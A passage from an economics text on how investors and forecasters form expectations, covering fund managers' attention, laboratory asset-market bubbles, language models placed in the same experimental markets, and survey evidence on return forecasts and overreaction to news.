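Marcin Kacperczyk, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Laura Veldkamp published such a test in 2016. In recessions, shocks to the whole economy become larger and investors demand more reward for bearing risk. Both changes make forecasting the economy, which affects every share, more valuable than studying individual companies. Skilled fund managers with limited attention should therefore study the economy in recessions and companies in good times.

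Attention can't be observed directly, so the researchers inferred it from the holdings of American share funds between 1980 and 2005. They measured whether funds held more than the market's share of companies that would benefit from coming changes in industrial production, and of companies about to report surprising profits. Holdings matched later changes in production more closely in recessions, and profit surprises more closely in expansions. The theory also predicts that in recessions, managers who act on their own research will earn more and hold portfolios that differ more from one another. Both predictions held in the data.

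This is better evidence for the theory than if it had been fitted to errors that economists already knew about, because it predicted when managers would switch. But only 38 of the 312 months fell in recessions, and there were only four recessions. Shares also move together more in recessions, so managers following a rule of thumb, such as moving into food companies when the economy looks weak, might produce some of the same pattern. The managers are also professionals with large sums at stake, for whom the theory is most plausible, so we can learn little from them about people who trade in their spare time.

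### What would count against these theories?

Critics object that a theorist can explain almost any error by choosing suitable starting beliefs or attention costs. In Lewellen and Shanken's model, price rises can either reverse or continue, depending on investors' starting beliefs. Farmer and colleagues did not observe what forecasters believed in 1951, but searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the later errors. In their simulations, forecasters reacted too little to news if they initially underestimated how persistent interest-rate changes were, and too much if they overestimated it. Those who started with the right beliefs made no systematic errors.

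Moll uses Sargent's phrase, the "wilderness of non-rational expectations", for the difficulty of choosing among the many alternatives to rational expectations. Models with attention costs have the same weakness, because nobody can observe how much it costs a trader to process a bit of information.

Farmer and colleagues use history to defend their choice of starting beliefs. The yield on British government perpetual bonds never rose above 6% between 1727 and 1951, so forecasters in 1951 had good reason to expect interest rates to settle down. The starting beliefs also allowed for a wide range of possibilities, and much vaguer ones would not have made forecasts more accurate on average. The beliefs are therefore reasonable, but other reasonable beliefs would have fitted the forecast errors less well.

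A stronger defence is that these theories predict more than the errors they were built to explain. In the dividend example, if dividends average 3 from now on, the overpricing falls from 10 to 5 after 24 years and to 2.50 after 72. Farmer and colleagues say that people should learn quickly when a quantity does not drift for long periods or when it repeats a regular pattern, as the weather does. Learning could not easily explain why traders misjudged a seasonal price in the same way for decades. Rational inattention implies that errors should shrink when the stakes rise or information becomes easier to acquire.

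Whether errors fade is a weak test of this view. Farmer and colleagues suggest that if the behaviour of interest rates occasionally changes, learning could go on for centuries. If so, an error that persisted would not be evidence against learning. Errors can also fade for other reasons. The decline in the value of Martin and Nagel's forecasts is consistent with investors learning, but also with cheaper computing or with rivals competing away a profit, as in Muth's account.

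The prediction that traders pay more attention when more money is at stake is easier to test, because it distinguishes a trader who optimises with limited attention from one who follows a fixed rule of thumb. Both may ignore the same news about a small holding, but only the optimiser starts reading it when the holding becomes large.

Some errors fit neither theory. Carla, who refused to sell her share at a loss, already knew what it was worth, so neither more data nor closer attention would change her mind.

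## Do people forecast with simple rules? Evidence from laboratory markets

Investors can dispute a share's true value for decades, but in a laboratory market the experimenter sets it. Experimenters can also separate bad forecasts from bad trades, although the first experiments were not designed to do so.

### Prices that find their level and prices that don't

In 1962 the American economist Vernon Smith published a series of experiments in which students traded an imaginary good. Each buyer had a card stating what a unit was worth to them, each seller had a card stating its cost, and nobody saw anyone else's card. The students called out bids and offers, and within a few rounds the price usually came close to the level at which supply equals demand, although no participant knew enough to calculate that level.

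In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams had people trade a share that paid a random dividend in each of 15 or 30 periods. Everyone knew the odds, so traders could calculate the share's value by multiplying the average dividend by the number of payments left. If the dividend averages 24 cents and 15 payments remain, the share is worth $3.60, and it loses 24 cents of value with each payment. In 14 of 22 sessions the price nevertheless rose above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Experience made bubbles less likely but did not eliminate them.

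Buyers in Smith's 1962 experiments had no reason to think about future prices, because each unit had a fixed value to them. The buyer of a share can resell it, so paying $4 for dividends worth $3 makes sense to someone who expects to sell at $4.50. But speculation cannot explain all overpayment. In 2001 Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott ran markets in which nobody could resell, and people still paid more than the dividends were worth. Some of those buyers must have misjudged the dividends, or traded because they had nothing else to do. When people both forecast and trade in a market, we cannot tell whether their forecasts or their trading decisions were at fault.

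### Six forecasters and a share worth 60

In the learning-to-forecast experiments of Cars Hommes, Joep Sonnemans, Jan Tuinstra and Henk van de Velden, people only predict the price. A computer trades for them using the pricing model's demand formula, so any mispricing must come from the forecasts. In *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, Anufriev and Hommes (2012) analysed all 20 sessions of this kind that the group published in 2005 and 2008.

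Six people took part in each session, as advisers to pension funds, and forecast the price of one share for 50 periods. They knew the interest rate (5%) and the average dividend (usually 3), so they could calculate the fundamental value (60 when the dividend was 3) by dividing the dividend by the interest rate. They also knew that higher forecasts raised demand for the share. They did not know the price equation, how many other people were forecasting or what the others had forecast. In each period they forecast the next period's price, having seen prices only up to the previous period. A perfect forecast earned 50 cents, one that missed by 2 earned about 46 cents, and one that missed by 7 or more earned nothing.

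In ten sessions the experimenters added a computer trader that always forecast the fundamental value. Its weight in the market grew as the price moved away from that value, reaching 18% when the gap was 40 points. In the 2008 sessions they removed the random shocks to the price and raised the highest forecast people could make from 100 to 1,000.

| Sessions | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Value 60, computer trader | 2 converged slowly, 2 kept oscillating, 2 had oscillations that faded, 1 settled below 60 |
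| 3 | Value 40, computer trader | Large oscillations |
| 4 | Value 60, no computer trader | 1 converged, 3 had large oscillations |
| 6 | Value 60, no computer trader, forecasts up to 1,000 | Long bubbles followed by crashes |

Only three of the 20 sessions converged steadily on the fundamental value. The session that settled below 60 then fell sharply, probably because a participant typed 5.25 instead of 55.25. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times its fundamental value, for at least three periods. By that definition, five of the six sessions from 2008 had a bubble, and the highest price averaged about 790.

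In four of these five bubbles, the gap between price and value grew significantly faster than the 5% a period at which a rational bubble would grow. Saxena and colleagues also tested whether each person's forecasts were right on average, and about 69% of participants failed.

The forecasts differed widely in the first few periods and then bunched together, although the participants could not communicate. Once a bubble was under way, nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction, so averaging six forecasts removed little of the error, whereas Muth expected independent errors to cancel.

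The individuals did not necessarily forecast foolishly. One participant in an oscillating session forecast exactly 60, the fundamental value, for the first four periods. Most of the others forecast less, the price came out well below 60, and the participant gave up and began to follow the trend. The experiment paid people for predicting the price, and someone who knows the fundamental value but not what the others will do cannot earn much by continuing to forecast it. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that people who can work out the fundamental value will coordinate on it, but weaker evidence that each person did badly with what they knew.

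### The rules behind the forecasts

The experimenters estimated a rule for each of the 84 participants in the 2005 study, using the last 40 periods. The rule predicted each forecast from the last price, the last price change and the person's own previous forecast. A simple rule of this form was adequate for 63 participants and typically explained more than 80% of the variation in their forecasts. Five of the 12 participants in the two converging sessions with a computer trader used an adaptive rule, which moves the previous forecast part of the way towards the last price. Three of the five moved it so far that they were in effect repeating the last price. Participants in the oscillating sessions mostly extrapolated price changes.

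Anufriev and Hommes reduced this variety to four rules.

| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.65 × last price + 0.35 × own previous forecast |
| Weak trend | Last price + 0.4 × last price change |
| Strong trend | Last price + 1.3 × last price change |
| Anchoring and adjustment | Midpoint of the last price and the average of all past prices, plus the last price change |

Hommes (2011) reports in *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis* that participants' trend coefficients ranged from 0.4 to 1.3. The last rule estimates the level around which the price has been swinging, so it forecasts better than the trend rules when a trend reverses.

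Suppose the last two prices were 60 and 62. If all six people use the strong trend rule, they forecast 62 + 1.3 × 2 = 64.6, and the price is (64.6 + 3)/1.05, or about 64.4. If all use the weak rule, they forecast 62.8 and the price is about 62.7. With the weak rule, the price peaks at 62.8 and then drifts back to 60. With the strong rule, it climbs for eleven periods to about 91 and then falls without any news. It falls because discounting takes more off a higher price, which slows the rise, and people then forecast smaller further rises. The swings under the strong rule then grow wider.

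The strong rule also earns well while the price is rising. The forecast of 64.6 for the following period is 2.5 below the actual price of 67.1, so it earns 87% of the maximum. A forecast of 60 would have missed by 7.1 and earned nothing, ignoring its own effect on the price.

The close fit of the estimated rules is weaker evidence that people use them than it seems. When prices move smoothly, almost any sensible forecast is close to the last price plus some part of the last change, however the forecaster arrived at it. The investors in Adam and colleagues' model, who use Bayes' rule to estimate price growth from past prices, would make much the same forecasts.

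### Switching between four rules

The four-rule model adds a theory of how people choose among the rules. A rule's score is 0.7 times its previous score minus its latest squared forecasting error, so older errors count less. In each period, 90% of people keep their rule and the other 10% choose again by the discrete-choice formula of Brock and Hommes, with an intensity of choice of 0.4.

Suppose four rules each start with a quarter of the people. In the first scored period, the weak trend rule's forecast is off by 1, the strong trend rule's by 3 and the other two by 2. Of the people who then choose again, 61% take the weak trend rule and 2% the strong one. Only about a tenth of people choose again, so the weak trend rule's share rises from 25% to just 28.6%. A rule has to do better than the others for many periods before it dominates.

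Anufriev and Hommes gave the model the actual prices up to each period and had it predict the next one. The table compares its typical error, in price points, with what would happen if all six people used one rule throughout. (The figures are square roots of the mean squared errors.)

| Session | All forecast the fundamental value | All repeat the last price | Best of the four rules | Switching among the four |
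|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Lasting oscillations | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fading oscillations | 17.3 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Value of 40 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| No computer trader | 23.9 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| Forecasts up to 1,000 | 372 | 126 | 54 | 54 |

The rational-expectations benchmark, which always forecasts the fundamental value, predicts worst in every session. It is easy to beat, since almost any forecast that uses the last price will do better. The best single rule is harder to beat because it can be identified only in hindsight, yet switching between rules predicts better in four of the six sessions.

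Anufriev and Hommes also tested the model on prices that they had not used to fit it. They fitted it to 40 periods at a time and forecast the next price, then did the same with a regression on the last two prices. In the session with fading oscillations, the average squared error was 5.8 for the model and 13.5 for the regression. In the session with forecasts up to 1,000, it was about 2,300 for the model and 11,900 for the regression. The regression beat the model in three of the 20 sessions. Anufriev and Hommes also describe their model as better out of sample than rational expectations, but their test on later prices compares it only with the regression.

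The model has two weaknesses. First, its rules came from the same participants whose prices it explains, and the values 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 were found by trial and error on three of the same sessions. Second, when the model was run for all 50 periods without correction, the outcome depended on how many people started with each rule. Nearly equal shares led to convergence, 35% on each trend rule gave lasting oscillations, and 66% on the strong trend rule gave oscillations that faded. The model can therefore explain why identical groups produce different price patterns, but it can't predict which pattern a new group will produce.

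It also obscures what individuals did. One participant repeated the last price until period 24 and then began to extrapolate, much as the theory predicts. Another kept using a strong trend rule despite huge errors at every turning point, and changed only in the last four periods.

### The same value under opposite feedback

Hommes describes experiments from 2007 in which six people forecast the price in a crop market with negative feedback, like Muth's. In a stable version, the forecasts settled near the rational-expectations price after about ten periods. In an unstable version, the price would have alternated between a high and a low value if everyone had simply forecast the last price. Instead, prices averaged close to the rational-expectations level and showed no simple pattern that a forecaster could exploit, but they fluctuated much more than they would have under rational expectations,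 and the participants' forecasts never came together. Muth was right that people would compete away an obvious cycle, but the participants did not learn to forecast well by doing so.

Crop and share markets differ in many ways, so Peter Heemeijer and colleagues designed a pair, published in 2009, that differed only in the direction of the feedback:

positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + shock

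negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + shock

The shocks had a standard deviation of 0.5, and people forecast one period ahead. The positive-feedback version is the pricing model with an interest rate of 5% and a dividend of 3, since 20/21 is 1/1.05. In both markets, 60 is the only forecast that proves correct if everyone makes it. If the average forecast is 70, the price is 69.5 under positive feedback and 50.5 under negative feedback. Someone who forecast 70 earns over 99% of the maximum in the first market and nothing in the second.

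Under negative feedback, the price reached 60 and people's forecasts agreed within about ten periods. Under positive feedback, people agreed within two or three periods, but on a wrong price, and the market price then swung slowly around 60. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that people extrapolated on average 0.67 of the last price change under positive feedback and none of it under negative feedback.

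Hommes ran the four-rule model on both markets without changing its settings. In the model, more than 90% of people used the adaptive rule within 20 periods under negative feedback, and more than 75% used the strong trend rule after 15 periods under positive feedback. This is better evidence for the model than its fit to the earlier sessions, because nobody had tuned the three settings to these markets. It also counts against the idea that people follow trends out of habit, since they do so only where it works. The switching theory predicts this, but a rational learner would do the same.

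### Larger groups, professionals and people who trade

In a market of six people, one stubborn forecaster has a sixth of the influence on the price, so Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans ran the same price equation with much larger groups. Large bubbles still formed. The researchers also told some randomly chosen participants that the share was overvalued, which sometimes broke up a bubble but not always. In an experiment reported in 2021, Anita Kopányi-Peuker and Matthias Weber had each group go through the market three times and gave some groups more information about the fundamental value than others. Sizeable bubbles formed at every level of information and did not disappear with experience.

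Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz compared groups that only forecast prices, groups that only chose how much to buy or sell, and groups that did both. Prices strayed from fundamental value in all three kinds of group, and strayed further when people did their own trading. Some bubbles reached three times the fundamental value. Forecasting experiments in which a computer trades optimally for the participants therefore seem to understate the mispricing that people would cause.

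Anufriev and colleagues tested the switching itself. Participants chose repeatedly between two ready-made options, a costly one that steadied the market and a cheap one that unsettled it, and received whatever their option earned. They made no forecasts of their own. The market was calm when the steadying option cost little. When it cost a lot, bubbles and crashes appeared as Brock and Hommes had predicted, but they faded during the session as participants learned to avoid them. The estimated intensity of choice was also much lower when the cost was high. These results held in larger groups and longer sessions. They support the switching mechanism, but in the theory the intensity of choice is fixed and the bubbles and crashes continue.

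In 2020 Utz Weitzel and colleagues published results from 116 laboratory markets with 412 finance professionals and 502 students. The professionals' markets were more efficient than the students', but they too produced bubbles when the experimenters put a lot of cash into them. An older experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino gave 32 professionals private clues about a share's value and let them see one another's trades. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, report that these professionals traded on their own information only 46% to 51% of the time. In about a fifth of cases they ignored it and reacted to others' trades instead.

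### Small prizes and no way to bet against a bubble

Critics object that the stakes are too low for people to think hard, but low stakes cannot be the whole reason why some people missed the price of 60. A perfect score over 50 periods earned €25, and someone whose forecast was off by 2 every time still earned about €23. However, the pay rule was the same in both of Heemeijer's markets, and people in the negative-feedback market found 60 in ten periods.

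A shared forecast of 70 cost participants almost nothing under positive feedback but all their earnings for that period under negative feedback. People who ration their attention would therefore put little effort into forecasting under positive feedback and much more under negative feedback. The comparison weakens the objection about stakes, but it does not distinguish rules of thumb from rational inattention.

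A more serious objection is that participants in a forecasting experiment cannot profit from knowing that a share is overpriced, whereas a well-funded trader outside the laboratory could sell it short. The computer trader in the 2005 sessions was a crude substitute for such a trader. It made the price swings smaller, but prices converged steadily in only two of the ten sessions that included it.

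Ernan Haruvy and Charles Noussair tested short selling directly in 2006, in laboratory markets like those of 1988. Prices came down, but they did not settle at the value of the dividends and sometimes fell well below it. Short selling lets traders bet against a high price, but it does not show them what the right price is. However, Muth's argument depends on traders like a hedge fund with a research department and enough money to wait, and the laboratory has no equivalent.

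### Language models in the same markets

Researchers have also replaced the participants with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Models cannot show how people forecast. They are useful for testing explanations, because a model does not get bored or excited, so a bubble among models must have some other cause. (They do learn from text that people wrote, and may pick up human habits from it.)

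In March and April 2024, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two OpenAI language models, forecast prices in Heemeijer's markets. Under negative feedback, the price reached 60 in 10 to 15 periods with GPT-4 and in about 25 with GPT-3.5. Under positive feedback, it settled slightly above 60 with GPT-4 and went through long, slow swings with GPT-3.5. Like people, both models followed trends only under positive feedback, but the copies' forecasts were more alike than people's. In one GPT-3.5 market, the bubble burst by accident when one copy lowered its forecast by 2.5 while its written reasoning still predicted a rise, and the trend never recovered.

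Language models have begun to look more rational than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that models trading with one another usually kept the price near fundamental value, in a type of market where people produce booms and crashes. In Hansen and Lee's version of the experiment with professionals, four models traded on their own information 61% to 97% of the time. They did this much less often when the researchers swapped the colours of the clues, so that red meant good news and green meant bad.

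Later results depend heavily on the language model. Saxena and colleagues ran the 2008 market with 15 models, using six copies of one model at a time. Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 Mini priced the share at or very close to 60. Five models produced bubbles, four in every run. The other seven did neither, and most of their forecasts were biased. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, matched people most closely, and its bubbles grew faster than a rational bubble would. It produced none with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a bubble needs forecasters who can extrapolate a curve but cannot settle on the fundamental value.

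The models that settled on 60 may have remembered the experiment instead of working out the price. When Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions, several of the larger ones, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, recognised the study and its main result. But o3, an OpenAI model that produced a bubble in every run, also recognised both, so recognition alone was not enough to keep the price at 60.

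The mixed markets are more informative about whether traders optimise or use rules of thumb. Saxena and colleagues put six different models together, only two of which had produced bubbles in markets of their own copies, and about half of 50 identical runs ended in a bubble. They also tested a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60, lost money and switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to reason in writing about what the others were likely to forecast, and it earned 535 points a period out of a possible 1,300, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini. It also made the bubbles shorter and sharper. A forecaster who can work out that the share is worth 60 may therefore abandon that forecast when the others don't share it, as the human participant did in 2005. So we can't infer that someone who follows a trend doesn't know the share's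 value.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, let 14 models trade in an auction based on the 1988 experiment, with a share worth 14 throughout. A market of DeepSeek V3 copies kept the price almost exactly at 14, while in a market of GPT-4o Mini copies it was typically about 10 points off. Llama 3.1 was as far off as GPT-4o Mini, but its successor, Llama 3.3, kept the price very close to 14. Across the models, a 10% rise in the latest period raised the expected return over the next ten periods by about 6 percentage points, although the share's value never changed. The models were also more willing to sell shares that had risen above their purchase price, even after Ouyang and Sui controlled for the models' price forecasts. Bubbles shrank when the instructions discouraged such habits and grew when they encouraged them.

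Finding the value of an invented share is also much easier than forecasting the price of a real one. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that existing models predicted a rise in 69% to 76% of test cases from large American companies, but the price rose in only 51%.

### An experiment that could separate the positions

In all these markets the best forecast depends on what the other forecasters are about to do, so nobody can say how far a participant fell short of it. An experimenter could solve this by putting each participant in a market with five computer traders that follow fixed rules. The experimenter could then calculate the best forecast in every period.

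Half the participants would receive the price equation and the five rules. An optimising trader with that information should forecast almost perfectly from the start. The other half would see only past prices, which is closer to a real investor's position. Rational learners in that half should make smaller errors as data accumulate. People who ration their attention should make smaller errors when the prize is larger, which the experiment could test by offering prizes of €25 and €2,500.

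It would still be hard to tell a learner from someone who switches to whatever rule has lately done best, since both improve with experience. To separate them, the experimenter could occasionally add a large random shock to the price, and announce immediately afterwards how large it was and that it would not recur. Suppose the price would have risen from 60 to 61, but a shock of 3 takes it to 64, as the strong trend rule had forecast. Someone who switches rules will then trust the strong trend rule more, while a learner will subtract the shock and see that the forecast was right only by chance.

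In a second version, participants would trade with their own winnings and could sell short, to test whether those who recognise a mispricing also correct it. If people who had the price equation, the five rules and a chance at €2,500 still extrapolated, the view that they optimise would be very hard to defend. If only those without the information extrapolated, and they stopped trusting rules that had worked only by luck, the evidence would favour the view that traders learn rationally.

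## Do investors' stated forecasts follow simple rules?

Surveys ask people with real savings what they expect from real markets, whereas laboratory participants forecast the price of an invented share for small prizes. Survey answers can distinguish between explanations that imply the same price. Suppose the share in the pricing model rises from 60 to 75 while its dividend stays at 3. Investors may now accept a return of 4% instead of 5%, since 3/0.04 is 75. Or they may still want 5% but now expect the price to grow by 1% a year, since 3/(0.05 − 0.01) is also 75. The first group would tell a survey that they expect a return of 4%, and the second would say 5%. Surveys can therefore test the theory that prices are high because investors are more willing to bear risk, since it implies that investors expect low returns when prices are high.

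### Optimism after a rise

In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) tested this claim with six American surveys taken between 1963 and 2011. Gallup polled individual investors, and four other surveys covered members of an investors' association, wealthy individuals, ordinary consumers and the chief financial officers of large companies. The longest-running survey classified more than 120 investment newsletters as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Although these groups have little in common, their optimism mostly rose and fell together. The correlation between Gallup's investors and the chief financial officers was 0.77.

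Investors were more optimistic after shares had risen. When shares had risen by an extra 20% over the past year, investors surveyed by Gallup expected a return about 1.8 percentage points higher over the next year. The past year's return and the level of prices relative to dividends together account for 69% of the variation in Gallup's answers, and for between 24% and 35% in four of the other surveys. Unemployment, interest rates and the growth of company profits explained little more. On average across the surveys, investors gave the latest quarter's return ten times the weight of the return from a year earlier.

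Gallup's investors were most optimistic in January 2000, when they expected a return of about 14.3% over the next year, and least optimistic in February 2009, when they expected about 3.9%. The S&P 500 fell by 2% in the twelve months after the first date and rose by half in the twelve months after the second. Two extreme months are weak evidence, but the forecasts did no better over the rest of the record. If they were right on average, each extra point of expected return would come with an extra point of actual return. In the Gallup data, it came with about two points less over the following year. That estimate is too imprecise to show that higher forecasts predicted lower returns, but Greenwood and Shleifer could reject a one-for-one relationship (p = 0.04).

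Investors extrapolated much more cautiously than people in the laboratory. Anufriev and Hommes's participants projected forward 0.4 to 1.3 times the last price change, while Gallup's investors projected forward about 0.09 times the last year's change. The horizons differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But even in February 2009, after the market had lost more than half its value, the average investor expected a smaller gain than usual, whereas a strict trend follower would have expected a further fall.

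The survey evidence was mostly against the claim that investors expect low returns when prices are high. Greenwood and Shleifer compared the survey answers with the expected returns that standard models imply. The simplest measure, the ratio of dividends to prices, is low when prices are high, and its correlation with Gallup's answers was −0.33. The correlation was −0.48 for a measure from a model by John Campbell and John Cochrane, in which people become more willing to take risks and accept lower returns when they have recently been consuming more than they are used to. If investors had rational expectations and the models were right, both correlations would be close to +1. A third measure, based on the ratio of consumption to wealth, was unrelated to the Gallup answers and positively related to one of the other surveys, so the conflict with the models varies by measure and survey.

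Investors who expect an unusually high return must be buying from somebody who doesn't. If everyone in the pricing model forecasts 70, the price rises to 69.5 and the expected return stays at 5%. Greenwood and Shleifer suggest that companies are among the sellers. The number of firms selling shares to the public for the first time had a correlation of 0.60 with optimism in the Gallup survey.

### The returns people have lived through

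An optimising investor would use the whole record of stock market returns, including those from before they were born. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) tested whether people do this, using surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007. For each household, they averaged market returns over the lifetime of its head, giving more weight to recent years.

Suppose the weights on past returns fall in a straight line from the present to zero at the investor's year of birth. The last ten years then get 56% of the weight for a 30-year-old and 31% for a 60-year-old. If shares returned 8% a year before those ten years and nothing during them, the two investors' experienced returns are 3.6% and 5.6%, although both can look up the same history.

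Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had experienced lower returns were less likely to own shares, put less of their money into them if they did, and were more pessimistic about future returns. They controlled for age and calendar year, so the result does not come from older people being more cautious or from everybody reacting to the same news. According to NBER's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a summary of an earlier version of their paper, the effects of good or bad returns early in life take a very long time to wear off.

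Part of the effect of experience on share ownership may have nothing to do with forecasts, because people with poor experiences also said they were less willing to take risks. But Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) report that experience also affects what people say they expect from shares and inflation. They argue that theories in which everyone gives too much weight to the last year or two cannot explain why a crash changes some people's behaviour for decades. Greenwood and Shleifer's respondents do seem to have relied mainly on recent returns. Both findings could hold if recent returns move everyone's forecasts up and down together, while older memories keep each generation's forecasts different.

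Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that Germans raised in the West were more likely to own shares if they had lived through stronger economic growth, but this pattern did not hold for those raised under communism in the East. If people followed a mechanical rule that turned past growth into optimism, both groups would have shown the pattern, so how people interpret their experience probably depends on what they were taught about markets.

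### What forecasters do with news

Past returns are only one kind of information, and a researcher rarely knows what else a forecaster has seen. A standard test gets round this by assuming that whatever made forecasters change their minds must have been known to them at the time. The researcher estimates

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

Rational expectations require b to be zero, so that revisions do not help to predict errors. Suppose a is zero and a forecaster raises an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. If b is 0.5, inflation averages 3.5%, so the forecaster should have raised the forecast further. A positive b therefore means that forecasters react too little to news. If b is −0.5, inflation averages 2.5%, so the forecaster reacted too much.

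In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to forecasts averaged across people. The slope was 1.2 for American inflation, so the average forecast reacted far too little to new information. They attributed this to forecasters' limited information and still assumed that each one reasons correctly.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the test on individual forecasters as well as on averages, using 22 series of forecasts from two American panels of about 40 professional forecasters each. The slope was positive in 17 series for the averages, but negative in 14 for individuals. The table gives some of the slopes.

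| What people forecast | Slope for the average forecast | Slope for individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The average forecast can underreact even when individuals overreact, because no forecaster sees the others' information. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 3%, but it will be 5%. Each forecaster receives a private clue that is as uncertain as their starting belief, so by Bayes' rule they should move halfway from 3 to the clue. Two forecasters with clues of 4 and 6 forecast 3.5 and 4.5, which average 4. The average forecast has risen by 1 and is still 1 too low, so the slope of its error on its revision is 1. Both forecasters used their own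 clues correctly, and over many such episodes the slope for individuals would be zero.

Now suppose both move three quarters of the way to their clues. They forecast 3.75 and 5.25, which average 4.5. The average has risen by 1.5 and is still 0.5 too low, so the slope is one third. But someone with a clue of 6 should forecast 4.5, and instead forecasts 5.25. That is a revision of 2.25 and an average overshoot of 0.75, so the slope for that person is minus one third. Individuals overreact to their own clues, but the average still underreacts because nobody reacts to anyone else's.

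Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction by diagnostic expectations, a theory based on Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people judge probabilities. People give too much weight to whatever the latest news has made more likely:

forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − forecast before the news)

Their estimates of θ average about 0.5, so forecasters react to news 50% more strongly than they should, as in the example. But Moll objects that theories of this type require people to know the rational forecast to exaggerate it. The theory also fails for unemployment and short-term interest rates, where individuals underreact.

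A negative slope can have other causes. If a forecaster who means 3 types 4 by mistake, the recorded revision is 1 too high and the recorded error 1 too low, which looks like overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by predicting the error for one quarter from the revision for a different quarter, and still found overreaction. Some professionals may also exaggerate to stand out from their rivals. Bayesian learners who start out overestimating how long changes last also overreact in Farmer and colleagues' simulations.

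These are forecasts of the economy and interest rates, not of share prices. The closest equivalent for shares is analysts' forecasts of company profits, for which Bordalo and colleagues cite mixed results. Analysts underreact when they forecast profits a year ahead but overreact when they forecast long-term growth, where upward revisions are followed by disappointing profits and low share returns.

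### Forecasting a series with known odds

The test cannot show how accurate a forecast could have been, because nobody knows the true process behind inflation or profits. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, avoided this problem by having people forecast computer-generated numbers. Each new number equalled the long-run average, plus a fixed fraction of the previous number's deviation from that average, plus a random shock. The fraction, called the persistence, was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, depending on the group. Participants saw 40 past numbers and then made forecasts for 40 rounds.

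If the last number was 10 above the average and the persistence is 0.6, the best forecast is 6 above. Researchers can therefore calculate the persistence that a person's forecasts imply. *Overreaction and Working Memory*, the 2020 version of the study by Afrouzi and colleagues, reports that the implied persistence was close to 1 when the true value was 1, but about 0.4 when the true value was 0. When the true value was 0, the last number contained no information about the next, but people still moved their forecasts about 4 points for every 10 points it was from the average. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who understood this type of process made the same mistake. People also overreacted more when they forecast further ahead.

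No standard theory fits these results well. A fixed rule of extrapolation would make the implied persistence much the same in every group, but people extrapolated less when the numbers were less persistent. Diagnostic expectations exaggerate the effect of the latest number on the rational forecast. When the persistence is 0, the latest number has no such effect, so the theory predicts no overreaction. Bayesian learning from the 40 numbers alone would not produce 0.4 either, because such an estimate has a standard error of about 0.16 and would be too low about as often as too high. A learner would need a firm starting belief that most things persist, which may be sensible outside the laboratory. Afrouzi and colleagues propose that people begin with the latest number because it comes to mind first, and recall older numbers only as far as the effort seems worthwhile.

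Economists are still trying to separate the explanations for overreaction in forecasts. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, designed an experiment to compare overconfidence in private clues, exaggerated ideas of persistence, and diagnostic expectations. Participants estimate both the current value of a random variable and its next value. Dividing the second estimate by the first, with both measured from the long-run average, shows how persistent a participant thinks the variable is. The difference between these explanations matters for whether people optimise, because someone with a wrong idea of persistence may be reasoning correctly from a false belief, while someone with diagnostic expectations may be revising a true belief wrongly.

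### Do respondents mean what they say?

Defenders of rational expectations have questioned whether survey answers are forecasts. When asked what they expect, a cautious person may give extra weight to bad outcomes, because money would be worth more to them then, and so report a risk-adjusted figure.

Suppose a share costs 100, the interest rate is 5%, and the share will be worth 130 or 90 with equal probability. The expected value is 110, a return of 10%. Investors pay only 100 because they dislike the risk, so they value the share as if the good outcome had a probability of 37.5%. With these risk-adjusted odds, the forecast is 105, a return of 5%. Risk-adjusted odds are by definition those at which every asset is expected to earn the interest rate, so respondents who used them would always name that rate. But when Gallup asked for percentage forecasts between 1998 and 2003, the average answer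 was 10.6%, while Treasury bills never paid much more than 6%.

Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) tested and rejected both this explanation and a looser one, in which respondents' forecasts are pessimistic but not fully risk-adjusted. Pessimism should make forecasts too low, but NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations* reports that after high returns, investors' forecasts are on average higher than the returns they later earn.

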